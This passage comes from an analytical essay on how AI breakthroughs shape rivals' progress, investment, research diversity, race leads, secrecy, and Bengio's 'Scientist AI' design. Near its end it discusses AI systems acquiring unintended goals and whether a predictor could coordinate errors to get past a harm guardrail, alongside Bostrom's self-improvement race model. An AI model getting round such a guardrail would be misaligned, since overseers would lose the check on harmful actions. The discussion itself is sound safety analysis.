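where $s$ is the date on which a developer starts, $d$ is how long development takes, $w$ is how long it waits before release, and $F$ and $L$ stand for the follower and the leader. A three-month lag could mean that the follower began three months after the leader and worked at the same speed. It could equally mean that the follower began nine months later, after seeing the leader's release, and finished six months faster by distilling the model. Only in the second case did the leader's success help.

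A more informative comparison would be between models that anyone can query and models that the developer announces but restricts to a small group, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview. If open-weight developers match restricted models as quickly as public ones, distillation cannot be the main reason they keep up. If they take much longer, access to the leader's answers explains much of the progress that people attribute to knowing what is possible.

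## Did money and research topics converge on what had been shown to work?

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, showed rival laboratories that the public would use a language model. They learned little from it about feasibility, because several of them already had comparable models. ChatGPT's demonstration of a market drew far more money than GPT-3's demonstration of the underlying capability had two years earlier.

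### An old model finds an audience

Heaven interviewed several OpenAI staff for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* and found that the company had regarded ChatGPT as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, told him that ChatGPT's benchmark scores did not differ substantially from the earlier model's. OpenAI had trained the model to hold a conversation and put it on a free website.

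They did not expect many users either. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. For the first two months, Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* gives more than 30 million users, based on two people who knew the figures, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites outside estimates of 100 million. Either figure would make it one of the fastest-growing software products up to that time.

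Before this, companies had reason to doubt that chatbots would be in much demand. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022, and it flopped. In November it withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of criticism. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because a chatbot that made things up might damage the company's reputation. These companies already knew how to build a chatbot, but they were surprised by how valuable one could be.

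### The first year

| Company | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, announced in May 2021 | a "code red" in December 2022; Bard, a chatbot, announced on 6 February 2023 and opened to the public on 21 March |
| Microsoft | 1 billion dollars invested in OpenAI in 2019 | a further investment, reportedly of 10 billion dollars, announced on 23 January 2023; a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February |
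| Meta | BlenderBot and Galactica, both released in 2022 | the LLaMA language models, offered to researchers on 24 February 2023; a new product group for generative AI on 27 February |
| Baidu | a language model with 260 billion parameters, announced in December 2021 | Ernie Bot, announced on 7 February 2023 and presented on 16 March |

Google is the clearest case of redirection. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (22 December 2022), relaying The New York Times, reported that managers saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to Google's search business. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* adds that Google reassigned several departments to build AI prototypes and products. Google could open Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release because it already had LaMDA. The code red seems to have changed what Google sold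 and how quickly it launched products more than what its researchers knew how to do.

Several of the other responses attributed to ChatGPT appear to have begun before its release. In October 2022, a month earlier, news reports described advanced talks between Microsoft and OpenAI about a new investment. ChatGPT can't have started those negotiations, though it may have increased the sum or hurried the signing. Meta's documentation dates LLaMA's training to between December 2022 and February 2023, so the team must have done much of the preparation before ChatGPT's release. Meta's new product group is more likely to have been a response to ChatGPT. Baidu had worked on language models since 2019 and needed only to turn one into a chatbot. The recorded demonstrations it showed in March disappointed investors, and its shares fell by as much as 10 per cent that day.

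Investors moved quickly too. In June 2023 the French company Mistral AI raised 105 million euros when it was about four weeks old, and Inflection AI, an American chatbot company, raised 1.3 billion dollars. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to 4 billion dollars in Anthropic. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI, which produces text or images, reached 25.2 billion dollars in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure, while total private investment in AI fell from about 103 billion to 96 billion. Investors were therefore moving money within AI towards the products that ChatGPT had made popular.

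### From a surprise to a building programme

The largest sums went into data centres. The totals below show capital spending, which is what a company pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. They cover Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta, and include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. The first two totals come from the companies' accounts. The 2024 total is inferred from *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), where Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' spending of over 210 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84 per cent of their spending in all of 2024. The 2025 total comes from a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026).

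| Year | Capital spending, billion dollars | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 150 | |
| 2023 | just under 150 | almost none |
| 2024 | about 250 | up by about 70 per cent |
| 2025 | 410 | up by about 64 per cent |
| 2026, companies' forecasts in October | 720 to 740 | up by 76 to 80 per cent |

Total spending did not rise in the year after ChatGPT. Microsoft's spending rose from about 25 to 35 billion dollars, but Amazon's fell as it built fewer warehouses, and Meta cut its forecast for the year in February 2023. But what the companies bought changed. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from 4.3 billion dollars in the three months to April 2023 to 10.3 billion in the next three. This increase came too early for chatbot revenue to have paid for much of it, so it is the best evidence in the spending figures that ChatGPT's popularity itself changed what companies bought.

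By 2026, customer demand was enough to explain why companies were building, without a demonstration from 2022. City AM's *Big Tech results* reports that Microsoft's AI products were bringing in 37 billion dollars a year by that spring, more than twice as much as a year earlier. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 sales grew by 39 per cent at Amazon's cloud computing division, 48 per cent at Microsoft's and 103 per cent at Google's. Microsoft also had 677 billion dollars of signed contracts that it had yet to fulfil.

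Some of that demand comes from AI developers, though. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its 625 billion dollar backlog of contracts. OpenAI can pay for its share only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it, so the backlog partly reflects the expectations it appears to confirm.

According to a Reuters analysis cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle doubled to 556.9 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026. That was slightly more than the 542.9 billion in cash that all their businesses generated. Current AI revenue alone can't account for spending on this scale, which depends on expectations of later revenue. Investors have begun to question those expectations, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 per cent on 29 October.

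Meta is a useful comparison because it has no cloud business to rent out its computers, yet it expects to spend 135 to 145 billion dollars in 2026. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded that the company did not have "a very precise plan" for developing each AI product. Better advertising has brought Meta some return, but much of its spending looks like a bet on AI's future and an effort to keep up with competitors. Such rivalry can continue long after everyone has absorbed the original news. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025 because of Google's progress with its Gemini models, although neither company had by then learned anything new about whether people wanted chatbots.

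### Billions for approaches nobody had shown to work

Some investors have put large sums into companies that had yet to demonstrate results, so funding does not only follow demonstrations. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, a year before GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors and later OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build AI that surpasses humans. The company planned no products before reaching that goal. It raised 1 billion dollars that September and another 2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of 32 billion, though it had not released a model or described its method.

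Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional networks used to read cheques in the 1990s, left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His alternative is a "world model", which learns from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, but not every detail of what a camera would see. His team at Meta had used an early version to plan simple movements for a robot arm. Investors therefore had a small prototype, but no evidence that the approach would match language models at tasks language models already do.

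World Labs, led by ImageNet creator Fei-Fei Li, had also raised $230 million by September 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 to develop a new kind of computer that would run AI on much less energy.

The three newer companies and Safe Superintelligence together raised about 4.7 billion dollars, roughly an eighth of the 40 billion that OpenAI arranged to raise in a single round in March 2025. The comparison is crude, since new companies need less money than OpenAI did, but it suggests that investors put most of their money into the demonstrated approach and smaller amounts into alternatives.

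The founders were also famous for earlier demonstrations, and investors may have treated Sutskever's and LeCun's records as evidence that their next ideas would work. If so, past success attracts money to people as well as to methods. ChatGPT may even have helped these companies by showing how much people would pay for capable AI, which raised the value of any method that might produce it, including methods unrelated to language models.

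### Measuring what researchers pay attention to

Research topics are better documented than investors' motives. The largest study of research topics is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026). Lu, Bao and colleagues collected 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and looked for signs that the field had narrowed after AlexNet, the transformer and large language models.

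They first picked out ten keywords from each paper's abstract. A standard formula favours words that appear often in one abstract but rarely in others. For each year they counted how many papers had each keyword and calculated the Gini index of the counts, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. If $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$ are the counts for $n$ keywords, the index is

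$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

The index is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if one keyword accounts for nearly all occurrences. With four keywords, counts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give an index of 0.25, and counts of 7, 17, 29 and 47 give 0.33.

Lu and colleagues found that the index stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. In the four-keyword example, a change of about this size raises the most popular keyword's share from 40 to 47 per cent. The shift is noticeable, but the field is still far from working on a single topic. The level of the index depends on how many keywords the researchers take from each paper, but the rise after 2017 appears whether they take 5, 10 or 15. Citations also became more concentrated, with their Gini index rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. AI's share of computer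 science papers grew from 40 per cent in 2017 to over 55 per cent in 2025.

They also followed individual researchers. They sorted papers into AI, systems (which includes networks, security and software) and theory, and labelled each author each year with the field in which he or she published most. The labels changed 918,862 times, and 53.81 per cent of the changes were to AI.

AI received 53.81 per cent of the moves, but with only three labels, a field can receive half of all moves without gaining anyone, if as many moves leave it. A move that ends in AI can't have started there, so at most 46.19 per cent of the moves were departures from AI. AI therefore received at least about 70,000 more moves than it lost (7.62 per cent of 918,862). It had a net gain in every year of the data, including years in the 1990s and 2000s when neural networks were out of favour, so no single demonstration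 can have started the inflow.

The labels are also broad. "AI" here includes fuzzy logic, QR codes and image encryption, so a researcher who moved into AI had not necessarily taken up neural networks. Someone who wrote two security papers and one machine learning paper in one year, then one security paper and two machine learning papers the next, would count as having moved.

Lu and colleagues estimate that the probability of moving into AI peaks at an academic age of 31.8. They define academic age as the number of years since a researcher's first publication, so somebody who first published at 25 would be almost 57 at the peak. They describe the typical migrant as mid-career because of this estimate, but the description doesn't fit a researcher of that age. The result does suggest that established researchers are more willing to move than one might expect.

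### Why 2017?

The keyword index did not move after AlexNet, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with the view that demonstrations concentrate research. The switch to deep networks in computer vision may have been too small to show in computer science as a whole. Deep learning might also have taken another five years to spread from vision to other subjects, in which case some of the rise after 2017 would be a delayed effect of AlexNet.

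Lu and colleagues attribute the break in 2017 to the transformer. Google researchers posted the transformer paper in June of that year and presented it at a conference in December, so hardly any papers published in 2017 could have responded to it. The plotted values are three-year averages, and if each is centred on its year, a rise that began in 2018 would already show in 2017. But even 2018 is early for a response to transformers, because BERT, the Google language model that persuaded many researchers to adopt them, appeared only in October of that year. Transformers could account for much of the later increase but are unlikely to have begun it.

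At about the same time, China published its national AI plan and companies were hiring AI researchers in large numbers. Facebook and Google had also recently released their deep learning software. Growing funding is a serious rival explanation, because grants and jobs in one area would concentrate research topics there even if no new result had persuaded anybody. But it doesn't fit a sudden break perfectly either, because private investment in AI had been growing for years before 2017 and would have taken time to affect published papers.

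A change in the mix of papers could also have raised the index. If AI papers already shared more vocabulary with one another than systems and theory papers did, keywords across computer science would become more concentrated as AI's share grew, even if no subfield narrowed. Calculating the index for AI papers alone would test this. Recalculating it without the words most closely tied to transformers and language models would show how much of the rise came from those topics.

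The study's evidence from peer review has a similar problem. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 between 2017 and 2025, which Lu and colleagues explain partly by an influx of newcomers to AI. But part of the fall may come from a change in which conferences the data cover. The International Conference on Learning Representations is the only major conference in their list with reviews from before 2021, and most of the others enter the data in 2023 or 2024. Lu and colleagues put each venue's scores on the same scale, which removes some differences between venues but perhaps not all of them.

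### Do bigger breakthroughs exhaust ideas faster?

The paper's boldest claim is that each breakthrough first increases the number of active ideas and then depletes them, more steeply each time. Lu and colleagues treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea is established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is dead once it fails that test three years in a row. Active ideas are those that have been established and are not dead.

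In each period they fitted the number of active ideas at time $t$ to an S-shaped curve borrowed from ecology,

$$L(t) = n_0 + \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}.$$

The count follows a curve that starts near $n_0$, grows fastest at time $t_0$ and levels off at $n_0 + K$. The parameter $r$ sets how quickly it grows. After a saturation date $t_d$, the model multiplies the curve by $e^{-r_d(t-t_d)}$, which makes the count decline at the rate $r_d$. The fitted decline was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer.

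This model has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, contains at most six yearly counts, so the model can closely fit almost any pattern. The claim that the decline keeps getting steeper also rests on comparing two periods. Lu and colleagues report signs of a third decline since the rise of language models in 2022 but say they have too few years of data to make a definite claim.

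The last years of the data need particular caution because the database was downloaded in December 2025, when it would not yet have contained all of that year's papers. Without the missing papers, some nouns fall short of ten uses in 2025, which disqualifies them for 2024 as well, and a few will appear to have died. This would lower the count of active ideas in the same years that show the newest signs of exhaustion.

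Nouns are also a rough measure of ideas. "Attention", "prompt" and "agent" were common words before AI researchers gave them new meanings, so the method would miss those ideas. The results held when the researchers used phrases instead of single nouns, which partly answers this objection. A more serious problem is that the share of new words must eventually fall after any burst of invention, because no word stays new. That fall alone can't show that the field has used up the ideas it needs for its next advance.

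Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in structural biology, around two major advances: cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. New ideas rose and fell after each. Cryo-electron microscopy came largely from academic laboratories, so the pattern does not seem to require corporate control of research. But AlphaFold's main effect was apparently to revive old questions that researchers had nearly abandoned. New ideas have also been rising again since 2024, possibly because of language models.

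### How much do companies narrow the field?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, had also found a turning point in 2017 using different data and methods. They studied preprints (papers put online before formal publication) posted up to August 2020. A program sorted the words in AI papers into 557 usable topics, and they measured how evenly the papers covered the topics and how different the topics were.

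On most of the study's measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after AlexNet in 2012, presumably as people applied deep learning to many new problems, and then levelled off from 2017. A successful method can therefore narrow researchers' choice of technique while widening the range of problems they work on. The data end months after GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT, so neither can explain why diversity stopped rising.

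On one preprint server, companies produced about 10 per cent of the contributions to AI papers, ten times their share in other sciences. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 AI papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company samples were less diverse in topic on all nine versions of the diversity measures. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning, while universities did more on health, ethics and law.

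The difference was less clear in a comparison of 188 individual organisations that allowed for how much each published. Only 5 of the 18 estimates of the effect of being a company were more than twice their standard error (a measure of uncertainty), and those 5 were all in the expected direction. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the organisations with the narrowest research. These universities also collaborated the most with companies. Of all papers with a company author, 60 per cent also had a university author.

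Company papers had influence out of proportion to their number, with an average of 26 citations compared with 14 for other papers. They still received about twice as many citations after adjustment for year, topic and number of contributors. Other researchers may follow companies because the companies have better results, release usable code or offer jobs. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim that companies caused the levelling off.

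If companies are the main cause of the narrowing in research, demonstrations matter mainly for their commercial promise. A company will favour a method that works on its own data and can improve its existing products, and that preference would narrow research even if every method had been shown to work equally well.

### Is convergence a loss?

François Chollet, then a Google engineer, made the strongest version of the complaint in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by perhaps five to ten years. He thought that it had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their methods, and that excitement about language models had drawn attention and people away from everything else.

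Sutskever told Patel something similar in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which everyone ended up doing the same thing and the field had more companies than ideas. He said companies liked scaling because making a known recipe bigger is a much safer way to spend money than research that may produce nothing.

Both men have an interest in this view, because Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence and Chollet has since co-founded Ndea, which pursues an alternative to language models. But Sutskever was also criticising a strategy he had helped to establish at OpenAI. His account of why companies chose scaling is more useful than Chollet's figure of five to ten years, which nobody has a method for calculating.

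Later events partly count against Chollet. In 2019 he designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Ordinary language models did very badly on it, with GPT-4o scoring about 5 per cent. In December 2024, six months after the interview, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent. Chollet accepted this as a real advance but argued that it came from what OpenAI had added to the language model, rather than from scale alone. Even if he was right, work on language models had produced some of the progress he thought it was crowding out.

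The usual defence of convergence comes from Thomas Kuhn, who called work within an accepted paradigm "normal science". Researchers who share methods and standards don't have to keep arguing about foundations, so they can study difficult details that nobody would otherwise reach. They also find out sooner where the paradigm fails, because they know exactly what to expect from it. The replications of DeepSeek-R1 fit Kuhn's description of normal science.

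Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about what will remain when the current paradigm stops producing progress, because the next one will probably combine ideas that few people are working on now. Their example is neural networks, which survived for decades with only a minority of researchers interested in them. A model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Klinger and colleagues describe, gives a reason to expect too little work on such ideas. In the model, researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would benefit from keeping an alternative alive, because whoever maintains the alternative receives only part of its eventual value.

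The life sciences offer better evidence that a dominant group can keep useful ideas out. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues published a study of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active. After a researcher died, collaborators published much less in that researcher's area, while outsiders who had never worked with the researcher published about 8 per cent more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders seem to have had worthwhile ideas that they were reluctant to pursue while the star was alive. It is uncertain whether a dominant method deters people as a dominant person does, and AI has no similar experiment.

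Measures of diversity are also relative, so they can fall while research on alternatives grows. If a field doubles in size while AI's share of its papers rises from 40 to 55 per cent, researchers still publish 50 per cent more papers on everything else. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. They also acknowledge that some variety may exist only because researchers lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. A small share of a very large field may be enough to sustain an alternative if the people working on it can get the computers they need.

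## What does the pattern imply for the path to much more capable AI?

If a company built an AI system far more capable than those of 2026, such as one that could do an AI researcher's whole job, earlier demonstrations offer some guidance on how long it would stay ahead, how much its rivals would learn from the news, and what the company could keep secret. They also offer some guidance on whether safer designs would still get a chance and whether accidents can redirect a field as successes do.

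### How long would the leader stay ahead?

If rivals mainly lack the knowledge that something can be done, they should match the first very advanced system soon after hearing of it. Leads in AI are already short. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

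In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at earlier technology races and estimated that the leader is typically between a few months and a few years ahead of its nearest rival. The Soviet Union launched a satellite about four months before the United States did and put a person in space three weeks before. The Soviets took four years to match the American atomic bomb, and about five to match American missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads.

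A lead of that size could be decisive or worthless, depending on how fast AI improves at the critical stage. Bostrom describes a crossover point, after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Suppose a project takes $a$ months to get from roughly human ability to the crossover, and $b$ more to reach a system far beyond any human. A rival follows $L$ months behind at the same speed. The leader finishes after $a+b$ months and the rival reaches the crossover after $L+a$, so the leader finishes before the rival gets there whenever

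$$L > b.$$

In Bostrom's example, the first stage takes nine months, the second takes three, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. If the second stage took three years, with the same lead, both projects would be in it together for most of that time.

A lead can also compound. If the leader's system makes its research four times as fast and a rival builds an equivalent system three months later, the leader will by then have made progress that would previously have taken a year. Nobody has observed a race like this, so the lags measured from 2024 to 2026 are a poor guide to it.

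Much of the followers' present speed also depends on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Drafting includes training on the leader's answers, copying efficiency gains the leader has proved, reading its blog posts and stealing its secrets. If the estimate is right, drafting as a whole saves these companies about seven months, so the bare news that something works must save them well under that.

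Compute holds rivals back, though by less than one might expect. As ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took. If the compute behind the best models grows fourfold a year, a rival with half as much is behind by

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 4} = 0.5 \text{ years},$$

and one with a sixteenth as much is behind by two years. A very large disadvantage in chips therefore buys the leader a couple of years at the current rate of growth, and less if the rival can train more efficiently.

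Tacit knowledge protects AI developers less than it protected the builders of the atomic bomb, whose design took Soviet physicists four years to copy. A trained model's parameters are the finished product, so a thief who copies them needs computers and people who can run the model, but not the skills used to train it. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that the largest feasible use of a model like GPT-3 would cost about 20 per cent as much in compute as developing it, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 68 per cent.

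Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats theft as the main threat to an American lead in AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that China has a clear path to competing unless American labs drastically improve their security. He adds that every month of lead would matter for safety, because developers in a tight race have the least time for precautions.

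At the present pace, rivals with enough chips would probably match a very advanced system within about a year, and sooner if they could query or steal it. There is much less reason to expect such a short lead if the system can speed up work on its successor.

### Would the news surprise anyone?

A demonstration informs people only if they had doubts. In the earlier search example, a laboratory that gave a capability a 20 per cent chance of being achievable gained 2.3 bits from learning that it was. A laboratory that was already 90 per cent sure gains only

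$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}.$$

The largest AI laboratories are probably closer to the second case. Their staff know that brains produce intelligence from physical parts, and they announce their goals years ahead. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Competitors who took him seriously could start on the same project straight away. His announcement could therefore direct research before anyone had built either system, as sociologists of expectations would predict.

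Governments could also race to build a system that nobody has demonstrated. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines an AI that would give the United States a decisive advantage over every other country. Advocates of a national project to build one need only claim that it is achievable in principle, and can leave open how hard it would be to build.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its first goal, an AI research intern, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

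Anthropic has published larger numbers for its own work. Its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and outsiders cannot check them. Writing code is also only part of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "we are not there yet" about a system that could develop its successor entirely by itself.

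The outside evidence is more discouraging. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to show how common such failures are, and authors may judge a different answer to their own question harshly. But these cases suggest the agents had more trouble with research judgement than with programming. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

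These doubts also weaken the claim that the laboratories would learn little from a demonstration. Brains are evidence that an automated researcher is possible in principle, but not that existing methods can produce one at a price a company can pay, and the 2026 figures leave that second point in doubt. A convincing demonstration would therefore be very useful even to people who had long expected it, because rivals would learn from it that they could stop spending on alternatives and put everything into the approach they already use.

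People outside the laboratories would probably be more surprised than people inside them. Governments and investors that had heard predictions of an automated researcher but not acted on them might respond once they saw one working, just as Soviet leaders gave the atomic bomb priority only after Hiroshima.

### What could a developer still keep secret?

Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* supplied much of the vocabulary for this question. It defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom distinguishes detailed data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable developer. He notes that just showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. He also describes attention hazards, in which publicity raises the risk even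 though the information was already available. The delayed public excitement about GPT-3 would be an example if it drew in new developers.

Bostrom thought in 2017 that the short-term effects of more openness in AI development were mostly good. He worried about the period just before very advanced AI, when sharing code, scientific results and possibly news of capabilities could bring competitors so close together that none could adopt a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance without falling behind. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. On this view, a company could publish how it contains its agents while saying little about how it made them capable, although the two sometimes overlap.

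In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and the political scientist Allan Dafoe asked whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it. AI researchers had often borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw usually leads to a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that this may not hold for AI research. For example, there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect the public from a new way of deceiving people.

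Disclosure can work well for software, as a case from October 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the company's defences. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the flaw and Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions. But fixing this flaw did not remove other developers' ability to build agents that find more.

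Cottier's recommendations, in his report for Rethink Priorities, concern what developers should withhold. He ranked new algorithmic insights as the most harmful thing to publish, followed by training data, trained models, software tools and training code. He suggested that leading developers should:

- discuss the risks of publishing important insights with each other in private
- stop releasing large new datasets, and perhaps let outsiders train models on the data without receiving a copy
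- spend more on protecting their research from theft

He also favoured giving outsiders controlled access to advanced models, and thought that limits on compute deserved the most effort. Cottier warned that he held these views loosely and that the next step should be to study them further. He guessed that private discussions had a 20 per cent chance, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 50, of leading the top developers to publish one less major insight a year. By "major" he meant something like the 2022 scaling laws from DeepMind, which cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold saving is worth

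$$\frac{\log 3}{\log 4} \approx 0.79 \text{ years},$$

or nine and a half months, to a developer who would not have found it independently. Multiplying by his 20 per cent gives an expected delay of about two months for each year's restraint. That is a noticeable effect for a few conversations, but very uncertain.

Cottier also thought it 70 per cent likely that the top three developers would publish less. A few months later OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's design, which fitted his forecast. He did not foresee that a Chinese company would publish a method that OpenAI had kept to itself, as DeepSeek did with R1. Even if three Western laboratories publish less, they can't keep a method secret when a laboratory elsewhere is willing to publish it.

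Once a system is in public use, its developer cannot hide that it exists, roughly what it can do or how much it costs to use, and others can use its answers for distillation. The developer can still protect the trained parameters, the training data and most of the method, and it can hide the model's reasoning text, as OpenAI did with o1. It can also limit the riskiest capabilities to people it has vetted. Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI put extra filters on the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and offers verified specialists fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

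Not releasing a model at all protects more. ChinaTalk suggests that if imitation saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay their releases by another six months, those developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries might then barely change. The American companies would also have time to test their models, provided they didn't use the delay to build better ones in private.

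The main argument against such secrecy is that it also keeps the news from everyone who needs to prepare, including governments and the owners of vulnerable software. A company that used an unreleased model for its research could move far ahead while outsiders judged AI by its older products. Amodei has proposed a partial remedy. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his principles for legislation include mandatory risk assessments when a developer starts training an advanced model or using it internally, as well as at release. Officials could then learn of a capability before the developer's rivals do.

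### Would the first design to succeed crowd out safer ones?

If a field tends to settle on whatever works first, the first very advanced AI may determine the design of later ones, whether or not that design is the safest. Language-model agents already have customers, software tools and most of the money. A safer alternative that arrived later would have to be good enough to persuade people to give up those advantages.

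The best-known attempt at such an alternative comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In an open letter published by Transformer in October 2026, Bengio recalled that he had played down the dangers of AI for years, until ChatGPT made that too hard. He began work on a different kind of AI in 2024, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build it. ChatGPT thus turned at least one prominent researcher away from the approach it had made popular.

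Bengio calls his design Scientist AI. It is meant to predict what is true without wanting anything to happen. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that today's models may pick up goals that nobody specified, both from imitating human writing and from training that rewards them for the effects of their answers. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this in three stages:

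1. A program converts the training material into statements that are either true or false. If a web page claims that a drug is harmless, the program records that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. It records only such things as direct measurements, completed calculations and proven results as facts.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement $y$ is true in a context $x$, given a fixed dataset. Its training never takes account of what happens after somebody uses its predictions.
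3. A guardrail checks each answer or action before release. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead ($p_1$) and if it abstains ($p_0$). The system abstains if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the system abstains. An answer that raises the chance to 1 per cent scores 2.3, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises it to 0.12 per cent scores about 0.2 and goes out.

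The paper argues that a Predictor is unlikely to get past the guardrail and do serious harm, because it would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Training does not favor such errors, and very few of the possible Predictors would make them by accident. If random errors hid the danger on one question in ten, and harm required ten of them to coincide, independent errors would do so once in ten billion cases. But the errors may not be independent, since a single false belief about the world could spoil all ten answers.

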